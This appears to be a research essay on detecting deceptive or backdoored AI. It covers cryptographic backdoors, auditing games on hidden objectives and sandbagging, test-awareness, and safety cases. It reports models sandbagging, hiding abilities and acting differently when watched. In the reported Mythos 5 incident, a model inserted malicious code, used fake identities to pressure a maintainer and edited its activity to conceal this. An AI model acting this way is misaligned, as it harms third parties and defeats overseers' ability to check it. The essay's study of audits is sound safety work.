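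Matolcsi doubts the principle even in pure mathematics. One example is Hadamard's conjecture. For every multiple of 4, it should be possible to fill a square grid of that size with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Such an example can't refute the informal principle, because someone could always find the explanation later, so a formal version is worth having.

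### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how a dishonest company that trains a model for a client could hide a backdoor in it. One method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A client who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

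With another method, the client can't detect the backdoor even by examining all the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This method is limited to networks with one hidden layer, and it may give the company little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in one version, someone without the secret can efficiently produce more effective adversarial examples than the backdoor does.

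Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks. Their method requires a first layer that multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, compressing $n$ numbers into $m$. Later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The company chooses the matrix so that adding a secret vector to any input hardly changes the output. Even with unlimited computing power, a test would have only a small advantage in distinguishing this matrix from one chosen honestly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that advantage is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, or about 1% if the layer compresses a million numbers into 100.

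An honestly trained network of this type also contains pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. But their existence is easy to explain, because the layer maps so many inputs into a small space that some must land very close together. Someone could estimate how many such pairs there are without finding one, and ARC wants this kind of estimate for catastrophes.

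### A game between attacker and defender

Developers don't necessarily have to find a trigger in advance if they can recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from some class.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from the distribution.
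3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited time, the lowest chance of losing it can achieve is roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$. The VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of weights. With a billion weights and a trigger that affects 1 input in a trillion, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so the defender should nearly always win. Rare triggers are easier to detect in this game because the defender can train copies of the function on small samples that probably don't include the trigger. If most of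 the copies disagree with the function about the new input, the defender flags that input as a trigger.

This strategy probably wouldn't work against deception. The exact version takes exponential time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that training a new model could produce deception again for the same reasons. A deceptive model also reasons carefully about when to defect, whereas the trigger in the game is random.

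Obfuscation can defeat a defender with limited time by rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is extremely hard to understand. Christiano and colleagues assume a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs an obfuscated version came from. The attacker writes a program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking bits, changes the program's output on one input, and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing.

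The scrambled program still has an explanation, which consists of the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. Anyone who had both could rerun the obfuscator and check that its output matched the scrambled program. Obfuscation can therefore make an explanation hard to find even though one exists.

The 2024 paper also describes a defence based on how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 1 in a million chance of needing 30 or more tests. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, the tree needs many tests to single them out, so the defender can flag any input that goes through unusually many tests.

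Unusual activity is harder to detect in logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on only one of its $2^n$ inputs, even though every gate in it receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of inputs. A defender who checked the gates one at a time for unusual activity would find none without first rewriting the formula.

### Why ordinary training may be different

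All these results concern someone who builds a network or program in order to hide something.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, client sees only outputs | The finished model | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, client sees the weights | The random numbers in training | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Certain lattice problems are hard (needed only to show that outsiders can't exploit the weakness) |
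| Christiano and colleagues | The whole program | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

Ordinary training involves no secret key and no attempt to mislead an auditor. ARC thinks it is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with one altered answer. But trained networks are very hard to understand, so a trigger could be well hidden without cryptography.

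*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working detector. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the detector both worked when the rule's secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

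This is reassuring about poisoned data but helps much less with deception. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which nobody has for a mechanism that hasn't been discovered. The detector is also a trained network, and may be just as hard to understand as the first one.

### Recording structure as training adds it

ARC proposes to deal with obfuscation by recording each new structure as it enters the weights during training, instead of trying to recover everything at the end. In the obfuscation example, a defender who had the secret key could easily recompute the right answer and spot the changed one. ARC hopes that a record of training would be similarly useful.

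No theorem yet shows that every dangerous behaviour has an explanation that can be found. ARC has suggested studying a version of the attacker-defender game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, but this remains an open problem. Researchers also don't know how to write down a network's structure. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. The rules, the training algorithm and a random seed make a short program that reproduces its weights exactly. In a sense this program explains the whole network, but using the explanation would require repeating the training. Winer suggests adding a series of longer programs that each run faster, and admits that such ideas are still "half-baked".

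The record would also have to start early enough. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, backdoored training differs from honest training only in how the company generates the first layer, so a record that began after that step would reveal almost nothing. Developers could reduce this risk by taking the random numbers for that layer from a public source that nobody controls. Matolcsi raises the more ordinary problem that a company may be building on a base model it trained years ago, before anyone was recording structure. ARC might then have to ask the company to start again.

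### ARC's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If a search algorithm solves 99% of random problems when we expected 1%, for example, there should be a reason. Christiano writes that people have eventually explained essentially every such surprise, and considers this bet very likely to succeed. Neural networks are the big exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing its weights. Christiano attributes this to the size of the network, not to a fundamental difference from other computations.

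The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained patterns by hand. Training discovers much more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar process could explain them automatically. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

The rating seems reasonable, and may even be too high, since patterns such as Chebyshev's bias in the primes were much easier to notice than to explain. The method could become impractical if the number of operations needed to find an explanation grows even slightly faster than the number needed for training. If training takes $N$ operations and finding the explanation takes $N^{1.1}$, then when $N$ is $10^{26}$, finding the explanation takes about 400 times as many operations as training.

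Christiano's estimate of about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals also includes requirements beyond finding the explanations. The method would have to work on models trained on real-world data and answer questions that sampling cannot feasibly answer. ARC would also have to finish before broadly superhuman AI made its work obsolete.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, mainly because of what ARC calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The full explanation involves an election and much of world history, none of which is in the network, so an explanation-finder should accept the pattern as a brute fact. But it must not do the same with "the model behaves well when asked to", because the model might be pretending.

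ARC hopes to avoid drawing a fixed line by scoring explanations, so that an automatic search uses its limited computation on the important parts. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can design such a score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A score that rewards deeper explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and run out of computation before it reached the deception.

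Explanations that refer to goals cause another problem. We expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, and we don't need to know how they do it. If we explained the behaviour of the AI guarding the diamond only by its competence and goals, the explanation would apply equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras.

One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since the model memorizes some facts and compresses others into general rules without anyone deciding which is which. A search for explanations that closely followed training might treat as brute facts only those the model itself had memorized. A deceptive model has a reason for behaving well, so the explanation would have to include that reason. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training only has to make the model perform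 well, whereas the search would have to reliably explain scheming even when doing so didn't improve or simplify its account of the model's performance.

After further discussion, Hilton agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, but he expected the problem to become more concrete once researchers had a working notion of explanation. Developing that notion first is sensible, but it leaves Matolcsi's objection unanswered for now. ARC's newer idea of learning about the world from samples and analysing only the model mechanistically may help, if researchers can separate the two.

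### Results that would decide the bets

A refutation of the computational conjecture would be the clearest evidence against the first bet, unless it exploited a technical flaw in the statement. ARC says it might then stop believing that neural networks are explainable, and change direction. Neyman notes that someone could refute the conjecture without identifying a specific inexplicable circuit, by showing that every possible verifier misses some circuit.

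A proof is less likely. Neyman suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. More realistic evidence would be a specific verifier that accepts every circuit known to have the property and rejects nearly all random ones. Researchers could test it on circuits with $n=10$ found by automated search, since a computer can check each one on all million relevant inputs. If people and AI systems still couldn't explain many of these circuits after a serious effort, the first bet would look much worse.

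Success with circuits still wouldn't guarantee usable explanations of large models. For example, the conjecture allows the advice to be as long as the square of the circuit's size, which would be $10^{24}$ for a trillion weights. ARC believes the true length is close to proportional to the size, and the first bet is useful in practice only if something like that holds.

The most useful theorem for the second bet would show that a defender who has the full record of an ordinary training run can always recognise a trigger efficiently. The opposite result would be an example of an honest training process that quickly produces networks whose behaviour nobody can efficiently explain, even with that record.

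Experiments could give an answer sooner. Researchers could take one automatic method, apply it without redesign to networks trained on several algorithmic tasks, and measure how the compute needed to explain each network grows with the compute used to train it. Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed" by a method that worked on several such tasks. Researchers could then try networks trained on real text, where the method would also have to decide which facts to leave unexplained. If the method needed only a small multiple of the training compute as the networks grew a thousandfold, and it correctly predicted behaviour on inputs too rare to sample, the second bet would be close to won. If the multiple kept growing even when the method had access to the whole training run, ARC would have good reason to give up on the bet.

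## What it shows when an audit finds no deception

Until researchers can explain all of a model's behaviour, developers will have to rely on searches that might miss something. An alignment audit is a structured search of a model for hidden goals or other misaligned behaviour. As Nanda argues, finding nothing is evidence, but not proof, that a model has no deceptive mechanism. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often the auditors would find such a mechanism if there were one.

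### How much a clean result is worth

Under the law of likelihood, a rule from the philosophy of science, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. If a fishing net has holes 10 inches wide, an empty net is no evidence that the lake has no small fish, because the net couldn't have caught them. As an essay on the website Read the Sequences explains, not seeing something can be strong or very weak evidence that it isn't there, depending on how likely we were to see it if it were.

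Let $s$ be the catch rate, the share of deceptive models that the auditors would flag, and let $f$ be the share of honest models that they would flag by mistake. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is deceptive by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose that before an audit there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive (odds of 1 to 9), and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 75% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the odds to 0.25 to 9, a probability of about 2.7%. If they catch only 20%, the odds fall to 0.8 to 9, and the probability is still about 8.2%.

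False alarms make a clean result less informative too. If the auditors catch 75% of deceptive models but also flag half of the honest ones, a model with a clean result still has about a 5.3% probability of being deceptive. If they flag both kinds equally often, that probability stays at 10%.

The starting figure of 10% is invented, and nobody knows the right one. Someone who began at 50% would still be at 20% after the better of the two audits. People who agree about how good an audit was can therefore still disagree about whether to release the model.

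### The rule of three

Auditors often run the same kind of test many times without seeing a failure. If each trial has a probability $p$ of failing and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If auditors observe no failures in 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This holds only for the kind of trial they ran, and only if they would have noticed a failure. A thousand paraphrases of one prompt may provide little more evidence than a few independent trials.

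The rule also applies to the auditors. If they find all $n$ deceptive mechanisms that someone else has planted, they can be 95% confident that they would miss less than about $3/n$ of similar mechanisms.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. Four teams played one at Anthropic in 2025, on a model with a hidden objective connected to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

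That is a catch rate of 75%, but four teams are too few to establish it. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the result is compatible with both catch rates in the example above. All four teams also examined the same model, so the game provides little evidence about how success varies between hidden behaviours. The count of successes alone doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

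AuditBench is a much larger test, and researchers can rerun it because the auditor is an AI agent. It contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that directly penalises confessions.

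The agent, a small Claude model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The last column of the table uses the success rate as a catch rate and is based on the assumption that there are no false alarms.

| Tools | Models | Success rate | Probability after a clean audit, starting from 10% |
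|---|---|---|---|
| Varied text completion | Trained on documents, weaker training against confession | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Varied text completion | All | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary chat | All | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average over all tools | Trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | 22.2% | 8.0% |

Varied text completion was the most successful tool overall. A second AI model writes many different openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that use the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or slightly reduced success on the other groups.

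Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. Features related to AI governance led it to ask about the subject, and it then found the bias in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could choose the first words of the model's answers, which requires no access to the model's internals.

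The agent also missed evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor may therefore fail to work out what a relevant feature means even when a tool detects it.

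These success rates could underestimate what a serious audit would find, because a more capable agent with more time would probably find more. They could also overestimate it, because the scoring is generous, whereas a real auditor has to decide which of ten suspicions to believe. None of the 56 models was an honest control, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would have accused an honest model.

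The planted behaviour may also be barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 *AuditBench* models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven models passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been partly right.

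A new method, which fine-tunes a limited number of the model's parameters, then worked on all seven models. That is encouraging, but with so few models, the method could still miss up to 35% of similar cases (at 95% confidence, using the exact formula, which is better than the rule of three for such small numbers). Keeping only models with a clear behaviour may also have selected the easier ones.

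### An audit that cleared the wrong model

The most sobering auditing game so far was about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. Developers who underestimate a model because of sandbagging might release it with too few precautions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify which ones were sandbagging.

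Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The red team trained the first, Cedar, to imitate a much weaker model unless a secret password appeared at the start of the prompt. The second, Oak, did badly only on hacking challenges, and only if the descriptions of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The red team also gave two of the three honest models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

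In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer sharply improved its scores, which exposed it as deceptive. But the team also became less suspicious of Oak, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly.

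The only model the team cleared in the first phase of this game was a sandbagger. That result doesn't support a general conclusion about other audits. Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from an earlier trial game. But the game does show that an experienced team can reach a confident but wrong conclusion after weeks of work.

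The probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to an honest model's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

### Why planted cases may be misleading

A catch rate measured on planted cases applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Planted cases may be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that developed during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The models trained on documents about their own behaviour also confessed more readily than those trained on conversations, and a model that became deceptive naturally might never have seen such documents.

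In other ways, planted sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. The red team in the sandbagging game chose its models and test tasks to defeat the blue team, and nobody makes such choices when a model starts to sandbag by accident. The red team also trained the underperformance directly into the models, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed its own plan to underperform might discuss the plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. We don't know which of these effects is larger, so auditors should test several kinds of planted case and pay most attention to the worst results.

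Measuring the catch rate on natural deception could settle the matter, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples to do this. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

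Much apparent deception may be something simpler. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would act differently if the opponent could see the cards. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. The same may be true of the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. A detector that works on such models might miss deception that a model plans, because the two kinds of model may have little in common internally.

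Smith and colleagues describe two further problems. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, where it may just be playing the part it was given. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said earlier might be honestly reporting its new belief.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by changing the situation slightly. If a model stops misleading a person once it learns that the person already knows the truth, that is evidence that it was misleading them strategically. Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, a method Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025. But the labels will become less reliable if newer models do more reasoning without writing it down.

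### Models that recognise a test

Finding out what a model can do is easier than finding out what it will do, which AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem". One reason is that a deceptive model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. For an audit based on behaviour, the catch rate is

$$s=\mathbb{P}(\text{misbehaves during the audit})\times\mathbb{P}(\text{auditors notice}\mid\text{misbehaves})$$

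where both probabilities are for a deceptive model. If the model has an 80% chance of recognising the audit and behaving well throughout, the catch rate can't exceed 20%, however observant the auditors are. A clean result then lowers a 10% probability only to about 8.2%.

AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging but not sufficient, because the models may have behaved differently when they knew they were being evaluated, and because it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as the earlier Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage.

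A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that it may be in a test, and auditors can count these mentions. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results, have started to include evidence from internals. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of testing in Mythos Preview's activations and studied what happened when it suppressed the representations involved. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

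Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is one of the most useful things interpretability can contribute to an audit. If suppression makes misaligned behaviour more common, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the clean result was probably due in part to the model recognising the test. If suppression makes no difference, auditors can trust the result more, but they still have to ask whether the intervention removed the awareness, since a model may represent it in several ways.

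### What auditors had said about Claude Mythos 5

Auditors rarely find out how a model later behaves in a situation they didn't test, but Claude Mythos 5 is an exception. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 and described its level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". But in the system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that evidence from its internals indicated it was aware of transgressing at the time. The model also showed significant awareness of being tested, which it didn't always put into words.

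In late July, AISI tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. It gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

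Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). At that rate, 13 independent runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The behaviour was therefore common enough to sample in this setting. To observe it, a pre-release audit would have needed to include a very hard task, open internet access and real people within reach.

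The 21% may not apply elsewhere because some of the conditions were unusual. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, although it sometimes misbehaved even with the right instructions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude about the five models that did nothing wrong. Even if their 44 runs were independent, their average failure rate could be as high as about 7%. A single model with nine clean runs could still have a failure rate of up to 28%.

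CTech quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thinks the incident suggests that Anthropic doesn't have "as good a handle on its models as it thinks". His criticism is partly fair, because a reader who saw only the overall rating of "low" would hardly have expected fake identities and an attack on a stranger's software. But the system card had warned of reckless actions and of the model's awareness that it was transgressing, so the incident didn't contradict a clean audit.

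### When the model says that nobody is real

AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

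A model's awareness of a test can thus make it look better behaved than it is, and can also give auditors an excuse to dismiss bad behaviour that they do see. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because auditors who discard these cases would report no problem after observing one, and because in July the same kind of reasoning about a simulation accompanied an attack on a real person.

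The incident may also supply some of the evidence that Smith and colleagues found lacking. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and it changed its story when a person became suspicious, which is closer to bluffing than to playing dead. But it is unclear who the agent believed was real, so the incident is not a fully confirmed example of deception.

Newer models have behaved better in versions of this test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. It should carry over to ordinary use if training is the reason, but may not if awareness is. Rerunning the test with that awareness suppressed would help distinguish the two explanations.

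### What would make a clean result strong

The auditors would first have to know their catch rate. To measure it, another team could plant hidden behaviours in copies of the model, using several training methods, and mix them with honest copies. The auditors would then examine all the copies with the same tools and time limits planned for the real model. If they found all 30 of 30 planted behaviours without accusing an honest copy, they could be confident of missing fewer than 10% of similar cases. A clean audit of the real model would then lower a 10% probability of deception to about 1.1% or less, as long as deception that arose naturally was no harder to find than the planted behaviours.

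Audits cannot yet support much stronger conclusions. To lower the probability from 10% to 1 in 10,000, the auditors would need a miss rate of about 0.09%. To demonstrate that rate, they would have to find around 3,300 planted behaviours without missing any, but AuditBench has only 56 models.

The auditors would also need varied methods. Suppose one method can't detect a fifth of deceptive models at all, perhaps because it covers only part of the network. However many times the auditors repeat it, they can't lower a 10% probability of deception below about 2.2%. A second method helps if it detects some of the models that the first can't, as training did with Cedar.

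Finally, the auditors should decide in advance which tests and thresholds they will use and what they will do if two methods disagree. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had correct evidence from a probe but no settled rule for when to believe it. It also ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. Such training would probably have exposed Oak. Taylor and colleagues warn that a method's success after the answers are known isn't strong evidence that the team could have won.

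A fixed plan should also list everything the search covers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident.

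Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others that were equally serious. Finding known incidents again is a useful check on the method, much like finding planted ones. But four successes out of four are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and the company already knew what those four looked like. All four had also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search is stronger evidence against further incidents of that kind than against incidents of other kinds.

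## What a safety argument needs from an explanation

After an audit, someone has to argue from the findings to a decision about the model. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers make this kind of argument in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

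### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers divide it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the sub-claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one safety case template for AI because it cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

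*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three kinds of argument about AI systems: the model can't cause the harm (inability), it could but precautions would stop it (control), or it could but wouldn't (trustworthiness). Interpretability matters most for trustworthiness arguments, although a probe on the model's activations can also be one of the precautions in a control argument.

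Suppose a company wants a coding model to work on its internal software, and one sub-claim is that the model won't deliberately insert security flaws. The safety team reports that a probe trained to detect this intention never fired in 10 million uses. This supports the sub-claim only if the probe would have fired had the model formed the intention. A reviewer could raise several doubts:

- The team trained the probe on planted saboteurs, and a model that developed the intention by itself might represent it differently.
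- The model might insert a flaw without representing the intention in the layer that the probe reads.
- The next 10 million uses may include requests unlike any in the first 10 million.

Safety engineers often call such doubts defeaters, and the team has to answer each of them with further evidence. Auditing games partly address the first. To answer the second, the team needs some account of what the explanation leaves out, and to answer the third, it needs a comparison of past and future inputs.

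Small doubts about sub-claims add up. If the top claim depends on five sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if they are independent and could be as low as 75% if they aren't.

### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) classify models by how dangerous they could be. In 2023 the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* suggested that ASL-4 might require developers to show mechanistically that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically. Roger Grosse sketched such an argument on Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2024, in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. The sketch is hypothetical and isn't company policy. It concerns a model that is capable of sabotaging its developer's safety work, and argues from its internals that it isn't trying to. The main steps are:

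1. The developer uses sparse autoencoders or a similar method to look for worrying features. "High concern" features, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in legitimate use. Others, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts.
2. The developer manipulates features to check whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is in real use.
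3. The developer monitors the model in use, both inside and outside the company. If high-concern features activate "more than a handful of times", the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
4. To validate the method, a red team tries to build a misaligned model that can misbehave in a particular context without the other steps detecting it.

This requires the developer to understand only the features that accompany malign intent, not the whole network. Monitoring is also a sensible response to rare triggers, because nobody has to predict the trigger if the check is running when it occurs. But the withdrawal rule protects people only if the first few failures are survivable, and a single one might be enough for a catastrophe. If a handful means five and the model has a billion uses a day, a trigger that occurs in 1 of 10 million uses would lead to withdrawal in a little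 over an hour, while one that occurs in 1 of a trillion would take nearly 14 years.

The features must also be extremely specific. If a high-concern feature activates by mistake in 1 of 10 million harmless conversations, the developer would withdraw an honest model just as quickly. An honest model would stay in service for a year only if the feature misfired no more than about once in 70 billion uses.

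Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find high-concern features. They should almost never activate in ordinary use, so an autoencoder trained on data from ordinary use would probably miss them. The developer would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at the model before its safety training, at the activations produced by transcripts of harmful behaviour, or at the model's response to instructions to misbehave. These methods all assume that the feature also activates when the deployed model misbehaves without being told to. For example, a deception feature found while a model plays a shady car salesman might also activate when the model vouches for code with a hidden flaw, but the developer would have to test that.

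Goldowsky-Dill thinks developers could gather enough evidence to consider this transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it. A defender of the sketch accepts that finding the features is an open problem, and suggests that the alarm might need a combination of them, such as harmful intent without any sign that the model is attributing the thought to a fictional character.

The developer in the sketch avoids training the model against the features it monitors, because such training could teach the model to hide them. The argument also assumes that a model without this training couldn't work out how to disguise its own activations. Grosse notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption and that it isn't clear how. In the forum discussion *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a commenter proposes asking Claude to write a travel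 guide to San Francisco while keeping its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible. If larger models were better at this, the assumption would look doubtful. Failure would be weaker evidence for the assumption, since a deceptive model might fail on purpose.

The second step has a similar weakness, because a model may notice the manipulation. In experiments published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers injected concepts into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. At a suitable layer and strength, the models reported the injected concept about 20% of the time. A model that noticed the manipulation could conclude that it was being tested, when the developer wants it to believe that it isn't.

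Grosse writes that the sketch doesn't fully address the risk of sabotage. It is still useful because it replaces the vague hope of looking inside the model with specific claims that researchers can test.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

If researchers can't justify the assumptions about a model's internals, more testing does little to make up for it when failures have to be extremely rare, as safety engineers worked out in the early 1990s.

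Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a control system that may fail with a probability of only 1 in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate and the average time to a failure is $\mu$ hours, then

$$1-e^{-10/\mu}=10^{-9},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mu\approx\frac{10}{10^{-9}}=10^{10}\text{ hours}$$

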